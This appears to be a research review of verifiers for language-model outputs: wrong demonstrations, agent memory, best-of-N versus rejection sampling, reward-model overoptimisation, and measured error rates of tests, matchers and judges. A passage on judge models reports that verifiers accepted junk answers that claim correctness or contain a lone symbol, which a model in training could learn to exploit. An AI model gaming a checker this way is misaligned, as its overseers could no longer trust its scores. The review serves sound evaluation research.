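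The same mechanism applies to the evolving-demonstrations method, but the size of the damage does not carry over, because GPT-3 is far weaker than current models and its examples had passed no check. Even so, using the similar examples scored four points higher than using none. Zhang and colleagues also report that one or two wrong examples out of eight did no harm overall.

*Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) found no such penalty for similarity when it tested ECHO, a method that repeatedly rewrites its self-generated examples. ECHO's accuracy improved as the examples came from problems more like the question. Rewriting may remove some of the mistakes that led GPT-3 to wrong answers. However, very similar examples seemed to risk overfitting after one iteration.

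#### How many wrong examples it takes

*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) varied the number of flawed examples in a prompt. Accuracy with four or five was about the same as with correct examples, but 40 examples with flawed reasoning cut accuracy by half on GSM8K and on a set of questions about dates. The evolving-demonstrations method uses at most three examples, so it falls in the range where the damage was small.

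An earlier study, *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), hypothesizes that if one flawed example raises or lowers accuracy compared with none, adding more tends to move it further in the same direction. When flawed examples help, they tend to help less than clean ones. The study found few cases in which flawed examples had a negative effect. A flawed example can still show the format of an answer and the kind of steps a problem needs.

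*Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023) had a model write its own examples, then examined 40 cases in which the model went on to answer correctly. Only two of these prompts contained more than two fundamentally wrong examples. That could mean that several bad examples usually prevent a correct answer, or simply that prompts with several bad examples were rare.

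#### Correct examples can mislead too

A checker can confirm that an example is correct, but not that it will help with the next question. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) gave models altered versions of mathematics problems, with the original problem and its correct solution as an example. Across the 279 harder alterations, adding the example led DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL to solve 24 problems it had previously failed and to fail 19 it had previously solved, a net gain of five.

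Newer reasoning models make similar mistakes. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), a model may copy an example's steps, and even its conclusion, when the example is worded much like the question. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes a case in which an example whose question had a very similar embedding but needed a different method helped less than one with a less similar question and the right structure. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of examples while keeping the answers correct, and found that accuracy could fall substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

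These results apply directly to a method that picks neighbours by embedding. They also make it harder to measure the harm from a wrong label. If the model fails a question after seeing an example with a wrong solution, the cause may be the similarity of the two questions rather than the mistake. A fair test would keep the same neighbours and change only whether their solutions are correct.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

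Research on agent memory includes a test of almost that kind. Many agents store their past work and retrieve similar cases for new tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared four rules for what to store. They used three agents built on GPT-4o-mini: one answers questions about health records by writing code, one plans short driving routes, and one identifies attacks on a network. Under one rule, the memory stayed fixed at the 100 or 180 examples each agent started with.

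| Agent | Fixed memory | Store everything | Store what a model accepts | Store what the answer key accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Filtering with the answer key worked best for all three agents. The model's filter let many wrong answers into memory. For the health-records agent, this filter was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. It admitted about 1,780 answers, but the agent got only about 750 of the 2,392 tasks right, so at least 58% of the admitted answers were wrong. The same calculation gives at least 24% for the driving agent and at least 26% for the network agent.

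The health-records agent still did much better with this mostly wrong memory than with its fixed one, possibly because a program that returns the wrong answer can still use the right tables and commands. The driving agent did worse with its memory than with its fixed examples, even though far fewer of the examples in that memory were wrong. It retrieved only one case at a time, while the health-records agent retrieved four, so when that case was wrong, it had no correct example to use alongside it. This may explain the different results, but the tasks also differed in other ways that the experiment did not control for.

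For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues then kept the retrieved cases the same but replaced the stored routes with the correct ones. The agent did better with the correct routes from the start. Over the run, this gap grew under the store-everything rule and the model's filter but closed under the answer-key filter. Because only the stored outputs changed, this is good evidence that mistakes in the examples lowered the success rate.

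#### Memories of advice

Other systems store general advice instead of whole solutions. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that judges its own attempts without an answer key. It writes up to three short pieces of advice from each attempt, about what worked if it judges the attempt a success, or what to avoid if it judges it a failure.

On 187 shopping tasks on a simulated website, this memory raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 39.0% to 49.7%, although the judge was right only 72.7% of the time. If the judge erred equally often on successes and failures, more than a quarter of the attempts it called successes had failed. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping some of the true labels. Success rates were similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and highest with a perfect one. With 187 tasks, each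 success rate has a standard error of almost four points, so the test could miss modest effects.

This tolerance probably does not extend to worked solutions. Advice to check every page of search results is useful even if the attempt behind it failed. The agent also has to consider at each step whether a piece of advice applies, and the memory keeps lessons from failures; without them, the success rate was 46.5%. In the evolving-demonstrations method, a wrong solution appears in the prompt as a finished example to follow, with no indication that it might be wrong.

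Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested wrong advice more directly. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same purpose, one containing a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. A coding model then attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. It succeeded on 23% with no skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect ones. If those averages held generally, supplied skills would help on average unless more than 85% of them were wrong. But the difference between no skills and incorrect ones is about one task, so the experiment is weak evidence of how harmful wrong skills are.

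A correct outcome can also produce a bad lesson. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find which of a user's GitLab repositories had more than 100 stars, where the right response was "N/A". The agent stored the advice to answer "N/A" whenever no repository had enough stars. On three similar tasks some repositories did qualify, but the agent followed this advice by answering "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version stored instructions to sort the repositories by stars and check the counts, and it succeeded on all 24 attempts. That version both filtered out lucky successes and hid the reference answer from the model that wrote the lessons, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

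### When the checker accepts the copy

Treating checker errors as random flips leaves out an important risk. If a mistake entered the pool because the checker can't detect it, the checker will accept copies of it too, whereas it will probably reject a copy of a mistake that entered because of a random flip.

The difference can be large. For example, a model might solve a question in 10% of draws and copy the mistake from a wrong example in another 30%. If the checker flips 5% of its labels at random, 32% of accepted answers are wrong, the same as without copying. If it always accepts the copied mistake and flips 5% of its other labels, 78% are wrong. The test with 5% random flips could not detect this effect because its flips did not depend on what an answer contained.

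The evolving-demonstrations method has only four rounds, so a mistake from the warm-up can pass through at most three further answers in a row. The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks, and each stored answer could influence all the later ones. Their experiments show how a wrong example spreads, but the accumulated damage should be smaller over four rounds.

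Storing whole solutions may also limit the spread of errors. Wang and colleagues had agents write guidance from past attempts, then either keep it for later tasks or discard it after one use. Discarding it was better in all four comparisons. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, where the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that stored past attempts averaged 53.5%, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored guidance. The evolving-demonstrations method keeps only solutions, so it does not write new summaries from old ones, although its solutions can still contain copied steps.

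*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that memory updates cause fewer problems in coding and mathematics than in work with apps and tools, and attributes this to cleaner checkers. It also finds that updates are still risky on SWE-bench, where a change that fixes one bug may be wrong elsewhere.

### Removing bad examples

To remove bad examples, Xiong and colleagues deleted a stored case if the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks that used it scored poorly on average. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the answer key provided the scores, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model provided them. The model's scoring errors had already let in bad examples, and they also caused good ones to be deleted.

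This remedy would not suit the evolving-demonstrations method, because each answer would appear in fewer than two prompts per round on average, which is too few to judge it by the results.

Another option is to keep the checker's score with each example. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores a score and a confidence level with every memory and uses them again when choosing what to retrieve. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, this did better than using the checker only to decide what to store. When selecting demonstrations, a rule like this could choose a slightly less similar example whose answer is more likely to be correct.

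The round in which an answer passed is a simple guide to its reliability, because answers accepted later come from harder questions. In the estimate for the 5% test on MATH-500, wrong answers make up 0.7% of those accepted in the warm-up, about 4% in the second round and about 18% in the third. Using only warm-up answers would exclude most of the doubtful ones and still leave the last round with about 425 of its roughly 475 examples. On MinervaMath, the same rule would remove more than a third of the examples available in the last round.

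## Checkers that give scores

Reward models and many judge models output a score instead of a verdict. A system can turn the score into a verdict by accepting every answer that reaches a threshold. A lower threshold accepts more correct answers and more wrong ones, so the same verifier can have many combinations of t and f, depending on the threshold.

Take a judge model that scores answers from 0 to 10, and a question with a solve rate of 20%:

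| Score | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 50% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 40% | 20% |
| 0–4 | 10% | 80% |

A threshold of 9 gives t = 0.5 and f = 0. A threshold of 5 gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and a threshold of 0 accepts everything, so both rates are 1. Plotting t against f for every threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the strictest thresholds accept almost nothing, to the top right, where the system accepts every answer. The curve for a verifier that guesses follows the diagonal, while the curve for a perfect verifier goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

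The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judge in the table has an AUROC of 0.9.

Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same question, so the relevant AUROC is the one measured within each question. Iyengar found that a model scoring patches on SWE-bench Verified had an AUROC of 0.79 when patches for all issues were pooled, but 0.75 within a single issue. Patches for easier issues tended to score higher, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help in choosing between two patches for the same issue.

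### What a strict threshold costs

For a single question, Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on the solve rate and the checker's ROC curve. As before, when rejection sampling has no limit on draws, its accuracy equals the checker's precision at the chosen threshold, and it takes 1/(tp + f(1 − p)) draws on average.

For the judge above, a stricter threshold raises accuracy at a growing cost:

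| Threshold | t | f | Accuracy | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 53% | 2.9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

A stricter threshold raises accuracy here because the share of correct answers rises with the score. In general, a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it gets no steeper from left to right.

The same precision may limit some forms of training. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards accepted answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible policy gives accepted answers in the same proportions as rejection sampling. Actual training may not reach that optimum, so the result suggests but doesn't establish a limit for trained models.

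### Best-of-N uses the whole curve

Best-of-N needs no threshold. With two draws, the system is right if both answers are correct, which has probability p². If exactly one is correct, which has probability 2p(1 − p), the system is right when that answer gets the higher score. So

best-of-2 accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC.

A yes/no verifier can be treated as a verifier with only two scores. Breaking ties at random is equivalent to joining the points of its ROC curve with straight lines, so its AUROC is (1 + t − f)/2. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the AUROC is 0.9, and at a solve rate of 20%, best-of-2 accuracy is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.328.

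For larger N, it is easier to calculate the chance of failure. Best-of-N fails when a wrong answer scores higher than the other N − 1. Any one draw is wrong with probability 1 − p. Let F be the share of wrong answers that score higher than this one. Since it is a random wrong answer, F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Another draw scores lower than it with probability

R(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)),

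where T(F) is the height of the ROC curve at F. All the other draws score lower with probability R(F)^(N − 1). Averaging over F and adding up the N draws gives the failure rate, so

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) × ∫ R(F)^(N − 1) dF,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. A perfect verifier has T(F) = 1 everywhere, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N, the usual coverage formula. For the yes/no verifier, it gives 49% at four draws and 63% at eight, matching the success formula with a random fallback.

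As N grows, R(F)^(N − 1) shrinks towards zero except where F is very small. The limit therefore depends only on how the curve leaves the origin. If its slope there is m,

limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p).

This is the precision formula with m in place of t/f. The yes/no verifier has a slope of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so its limit is 1.8/2.6, or 69%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, as with the judge in the first table, the limit is 100%.

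### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

A very strict threshold and a very large N both return answers from the top of the score range, so the two methods approach the same limit. Before that, rejection sampling gets more from the same average number of draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is at least as accurate as best-of-N whenever the ROC curve is concave. For the yes/no verifier at a solve rate of 20%:

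| Average draws allowed | Rejection sampling | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | 55% | 42% |
| 4 | 69% | 49% |
| 8 | 69% | 63% |
| 16 | 69% | 69% |

Rejection sampling at this verifier's own threshold takes 3.8 draws on average. To bring the average down to two, the system accepts, at random, 32% of the answers that the verifier rejects.

With a yes/no verifier, rejection sampling's advantage over best-of-N comes entirely from stopping early. A best-of-4 system that stops at its first accepted answer takes 2.7 draws on average and is still right 49% of the time, exactly as often as rejection sampling tuned to the same average. With finer scores, best-of-N has no such obvious stopping point, because a later answer could always score higher.

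The saving is an average, and some questions take much longer. At 3.8 draws on average, about 5% of questions need more than ten.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. The verifier model reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and they averaged the scores. They drew 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions, estimated the ROC curves, and used them to predict accuracy. The predictions were very close. On one question, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator, the errors were below one percentage point. However, they simulated selection on the same answers they had used to estimate the curves. The match therefore confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that a curve estimated from one batch of answers will predict results on another.

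Their test on all of GSM8K and MATH-500 goes beyond the theory, which covers only single questions. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored them. On both datasets, rejection sampling did better at small budgets and best-of-N caught up at larger ones, even though rejection sampling had to use the same threshold for every question.

### Why small budgets don't predict large ones

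Verifiers with the same AUROC can produce very different best-of-N accuracy. The three below all have an AUROC of 0.9 on a question with a solve rate of 20%. "Yes/no" is the verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and "reliable top" is the judge from the first table. "Unreliable top" gives its highest score to 5% of the wrong answers and no correct ones, its middle score to every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and its lowest score to the remaining 85% of the wrong answers.

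| Draws | Yes/no | Reliable top | Unreliable top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 49% | 51% | 45% |
| 8 | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| 16 | 69% | 88% | 37% |
| 64 | 69% | 99.9% | 5% |
| No limit | 69% | 100% | 0% |

Experiments with one or two draws cannot distinguish these verifiers. At four draws, the differences are still so small that a test on 100 questions could easily miss them.

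With few draws, the verifier mainly has to reject the many poor answers, and most verifiers can do that. As the number of draws grows, the sample contains several good-looking answers, and the result depends on how accurately the verifier ranks the answers it scores highest. These two abilities correspond to opposite ends of the ROC curve, and performance at one end is a poor predictor of performance at the other.

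Dorner and colleagues prove that for almost any best-of-N results up to some number of draws, there are verifiers that match those results arbitrarily closely but whose accuracy goes to 0% or 100% as the number of draws grows. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't fall, but it can still approach 100%. They saw a milder case on one GSM8K question, where several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three draws and then separated. On the whole of GSM8K, the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter verifiers also did equally well at small budgets, but a clear gap opened at larger ones.

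*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two verifiers differ only in the accuracy of the top-scoring share δ of answers, their best-of-N accuracy differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of answers can therefore change accuracy by at most one percentage point at ten draws, but by up to 63 points at a thousand, so tests with few draws can miss it.

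The results of top-score selection are therefore hard to forecast. Iyengar predicted them on SWE-bench Verified from a few patches per issue. One forecast was five points too high when it used the tails of the actual score distribution, and seven points too low when it assumed the tails of a bell curve. The formula that had worked well for accept/reject selection was off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple power law.

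### Precision at the top of the range

Iyengar proves that the accuracy of top-score selection approaches the precision of the highest score that occurs. Picking at random among accepted answers gives their average precision instead, which can be higher or lower. With the reliable-top verifier and a threshold at the middle score, random picking levels off at 53% and top-score selection at 100%. With the unreliable-top verifier, random picking levels off at 62.5%, while top-score selection peaks at 49% and then falls to zero. A stricter threshold would also make rejection sampling worse with the unreliable-top verifier.

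Real scores show a similar contrast between subjects. Weaver, from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combines the outputs of many weak verifiers into one score. Iyengar used it to choose among answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Weaver score, 4 to 64 answers | 86–93% | about 43% |
| Verdicts of judge models | about 81% | 46–49% with one call per answer |

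The answers with the highest Weaver scores were nearly always correct on MATH-500, but more than half were wrong on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, the system would have done better using a single judge's verdict on each answer. A checker's highest scores may therefore be unreliable on one subject even if they are reliable on another.

On SWE-bench Verified, choosing the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold Iyengar tried with two or more patches. Some of that advantage may come from best-of-N's built-in fallback.

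### When more answers lower accuracy

Gui and colleagues rewrite best-of-N accuracy in a form that shows when it can fall. Let Q(u) be the chance that an answer is correct if it scores higher than a share u of all answers. Then

accuracy = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N − 1) du,

again from 0 to 1. The factor N × u^(N − 1) is a weight that moves towards the top scores as N grows. At 64 draws, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile.

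If higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be correct, choosing them more often can't lower accuracy. This condition holds exactly when the ROC curve is concave, because the slope of the curve at any threshold is the share of correct answers at that score divided by the share of wrong ones. Accuracy can therefore fall on a question only if its ROC curve is not concave. Even then it may not fall, because a dip in the chance of being correct in the middle of the score range can average out.

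The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 samples must have come from problems of this kind.

#### Wide and narrow score distributions

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve. Drawing two answers instead of one then raises accuracy if correct answers have the higher average score. With very many draws, the highest score almost always comes from the group with the wider spread. If correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero, however large the gap between the averages.

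The turn comes at roughly

N = exp( (gap between the averages)² / (2 × (difference between the standard deviations)²) ).

With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the predicted turning point is about 7 draws. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, it is about 3,000 draws. A modest error in measuring the spread can therefore change the prediction by a factor of hundreds.

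Gui and colleagues study a related model, in which the score equals an answer's true quality plus random error. If the errors follow the same bell curve for every answer, accuracy keeps improving as more answers are sampled. If extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve, accuracy eventually returns to that of a single random answer, because a very high score is then almost always due to an extreme error, which is equally likely for correct and wrong answers. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, accuracy can fall below that of a random answer even when the errors follow a bell curve, which agrees with the result of Yano and colleagues.

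#### How often it happens

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. They take this as a sign that harmful oversampling is common. The evidence is indirect, because we can infer little about the top 0.1% of scores from the spread of all of them. When they tested best-of-N directly, accuracy fell in some settings and improved slowly or levelled off in others.

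Gui and colleagues found few failures in smaller pools. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 model-task pairs, all on MBPP+ programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 points by 32. With three other reward models, accuracy began to fall at the first extra draw, and the losses were 7.6 to 17.1 points. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K, none of four reward models caused a clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer.

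The two studies are compatible. Pools of 32 or 256 answers are too small to reveal a defect that affects one answer in several thousand, but Yano and colleagues had far larger pools.

The data from Gui and colleagues also soften the warning that AUROC, which measures average ranking accuracy, can in theory miss poor ranking among the top-scoring answers. Across their 65 combinations, AUROC was almost as good as a direct measure of the top scores at identifying cases where limiting N would help. Reward models that ranked badly at the top mostly ranked badly overall. But limiting N would have helped in only nine of the 130 test cases, so the comparison between the two measures is imprecise.

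### Overoptimisation and bounds based on average error

Researchers on reward models call this kind of decline overoptimisation, and usually cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Gui and colleagues cite it for the observation that optimising against a reward model can raise the predicted reward while the true quality falls. True quality in that research can be a matter of degree. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues' result narrows the cause to non-concave ROC curves.

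*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) bounds the performance of best-of-N using the mean squared error between the score and the true reward. As Yano and colleagues summarise it, a larger N brings gains from having more answers to choose from and losses from score errors, and overoptimisation begins when the losses outweigh the gains.

These bounds also use a quantity called coverage, which here does not mean pass@N. It measures how much more often an ideal system would give its answers than the generator does. A system that always answers correctly, and otherwise keeps the generator's mix of answers, makes each correct answer 1/p times as likely, so its coverage is 1/p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the score errors on that system's answers is at most

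√(coverage × mean squared error).

With a solve rate of 20% and a mean squared error of 0.01, the bound is √(0.01/0.2) = √0.05, or about 0.22. It requires only these two numbers and applies to graded quality as well as right and wrong answers. But the mean squared error averages over all answers, while best-of-N returns only the top-scoring one.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while squared error also depends on their scale. For example, suppose a verifier gives correct answers 0.9, 99% of wrong answers 0, and the other 1% of wrong answers 1. At a solve rate of 20%, its mean squared error is 0.01. Best-of-16 is right 86% of the time and best-of-500 only 2%. A verifier that gives correct answers 0.1 and wrong ones 0 has a mean squared error sixteen times as large, yet it always picks a correct answer if any of the samples is correct.

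Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious selection rule. According to Gui and colleagues, its performance does not decline as the number of samples grows.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* combines coverage with the verifier's error rates. The optimal-transport analysis assumes a yes/no verifier and sets a limit, β, on the coverage of the ideal system. With a solve rate p, the best accuracy that the limit allows is

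p + √(p(1 − p)(β − 1)), up to a maximum of 100%.

At p = 0.2, that is 60% for β = 2 and 100% for β = 5. The analysis then calculates how far a real system falls short of this ideal. While β is small, the shortfall grows with the square root of β − 1, as the ideal moves further from what the generator normally produces. In a middle range, a good verifier can reduce it. Once β is large enough, the shortfall stays constant at

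(1 − p) × (1 − pJ/s),

where J = t − f, known as Youden's index, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts a draw. The paper presents this as a refinement of Huang and colleagues' finding that the shortfall scales with the square root of coverage, because the pattern depends on the verifier and does not hold at every coverage level.

The constant shortfall equals 1 minus the verifier's precision. For the yes/no verifier, whose precision is 69%, it is 31%. A verifier with a high J can still have a large shortfall. At a solve rate of 20%, a verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.1 has a J of 0.9 and a shortfall of 29%, while one with t = 0.5 and f = 0 has a J of 0.5 and no shortfall.

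The paper's sampling methods also require a value for s in advance. Its experiments used a range of guesses for s, and wrong guesses changed the accuracy. A ROC curve gives exact results without a limit on coverage, but someone has to label enough high-scoring answers to measure its slope near the origin, where errors most affect results for large budgets.

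## How often real checkers are wrong

The earlier examples assumed values for t and f. Researchers measure the real values by comparing a checker's verdicts with more reliable labels from a larger test suite, a stronger model or a human expert. Those labels also contain mistakes, so every measured rate depends on where the labels came from.

### Unit tests

Iyengar measured the false positive rate of HumanEval's original tests on programs from 17 models, counting a program as correct if it passed the extended tests of HumanEval+. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Models that solved more tasks in one attempt almost always had higher false positive rates (rank correlation 0.97). The correlation was 0.95 for ten models on MBPP+, and the rates rose in the same order on CodeContests. A false positive rate measured on one model's programs can therefore be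 wrong by a factor of twenty for another model's programs.

Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes. A program that fails only on a rare input will pass a short test suite, while one based on a misunderstanding of the task usually won't. A strong model also solves most tasks, so its few wrong programs may come mainly from tasks with tricky edge cases that the original tests leave out.

The extended tests are not a perfect standard either. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Most contained logical errors or mishandled an edge case, but some were only too slow. Some HumanEval tasks also don't specify how to handle unusual inputs such as an empty list, so a program can fail for a choice that the instructions left open. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that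 extended tests rejected, but inspection found that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong. If all the programs that both sets of tests rejected were wrong, the true false positive rate was about 8%.

This kind of comparison reveals little about false negatives. The extended suites build on the original tests, so they often contain the same mistakes that make those tests reject correct programs.

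### Stronger models and false positives

Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs make up a smaller share of the programs accepted from a stronger model. An earlier example used invented rates to show how this finding fits with Iyengar's result. The table repeats that calculation with the two measured false positive rates. The solve rates are still assumed, and the tests again accept every correct program.

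| | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed solve rate | 10% | 90% |
| Measured false positive rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Correct programs accepted, out of 1,000 drawn | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs accepted, out of 1,000 drawn | 14 | 31 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

GPT-4o's wrong programs pass 21 times as often as the other model's, but its odds of writing a correct program are 81 times as high, so its accepted programs are more reliable. If GPT-4o solved only about 70% of the tasks and the false positive rates stayed the same, the two models' accepted programs would be equally reliable. If it solved fewer, as it might on a harder benchmark, its accepted programs would be less reliable than the other model's.

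For verifiers that give scores, the effect of generator strength on how often wrong answers pass can disappear when each generator has its own threshold. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama 3.1 models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models passed wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter model more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter model. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still did, about what chance would produce. The reward models had generally given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether they were right or wrong.

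Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that had no answer key and whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generator became stronger. Anyone who switches to a new generator should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again.

### Answer matchers

Rule-based answer matchers mostly err in the other direction. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the reference answer, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. These are the false negative rates:

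| Matcher | MATH | Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics set | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mainly text comparison | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The matchers marked some correct answers as wrong because they were written differently from the key, such as 45° instead of π/4, or a written-out formula instead of a binomial coefficient. They also rejected more correct answers from reasoning models than from weaker models.

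These matchers had a precision of at least 98%, meaning that at least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct. The false positive rate this implies depends on the share of all answers that were correct. Math-Verify's precision on Skywork-OR1 was 98.8%, which implies a false positive rate of about 2.5% if 70% of the answers were correct and nearly 10% if 90% were. The audit by Rao and colleagues found many more errors among accepted answers, but its reviewers may have been judging the reasoning as well as the result.

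A larger audit, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), measured errors as a share of rejected answers. It drew four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Prime Verifier, a widely used matcher, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models both judged 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, to be correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 answers found one mistake in the models' judgments.

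The 38.5% is the chance that a rejected answer is correct, not the chance that the matcher rejects a correct answer. If the matcher accepted almost all of the remaining answers, and almost all of those were correct, its false negative rate was about 10%. That is close to the mathematics rates in the table and to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite for a rule-based matcher on MATH-500. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the manual check covered only answers that both models had approved and would not have included correct answers that either model had missed.

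The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality. As in the earlier example of "1/2" and "0.5", errors like these tend to recur across answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between matching failures on eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

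A matcher's settings matter as much as the choice of software. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. Two configurations of one library disagreed on half of them. The rewrites were artificial, so these percentages don't predict how often a matcher would reject a model's own answers. The audit also found a false positive in one matcher's rules, which accepted answers off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

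#### Language models as matchers

A language model can recover many of the correct answers that rule-based checkers reject. Huang and colleagues gave the answers that Math-Verify had rejected to general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers. On Skywork-OR1, the combined false negative rate fell from 12% to 2%, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 2.0%. A reasoning model of the same size without that training only lowered the false negative rate to 10%, and it raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong to 4.6%.

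Error rates measured on ordinary answers do not apply to answers designed to deceive. Huang and colleagues replaced the answers to 471 problems with junk. General-verifier accepted 22% of the junk answers that opened with a phrase such as a claim that the answer was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, accepted 44% of those that were just an empty symbol, such as a single bracket. XVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of every kind of junk in the main comparison. A generator trying to solve the problem will rarely write such answers, so the weakness matters more in training, where a model can learn to produce them.

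### Judge models

Judges that work without an answer key make far more errors. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judge models on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which answered each MATH-500 problem 100 times. According to the correctness labels supplied with the data, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raised the share that were correct from about 78% to about 87%.

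Gupta and Joshi collect other measurements from earlier studies. The table shows the precision each pair of rates would give on questions with a 20% or 80% solve rate.

| Verifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision at 20% | Precision at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher, MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 38% | 91% |
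| One of eight judges at random, MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 31% | 88% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, artificial errors | 60.8% | 2.0% | 88% | 99% |

The random judge accepts the largest share of correct answers but has the lowest precision. The reward model rejects four correct answers in ten but has much higher precision than either language model. However, the wrong answers in its test were deliberately corrupted copies, which may be easier to spot than a generator's own mistakes.

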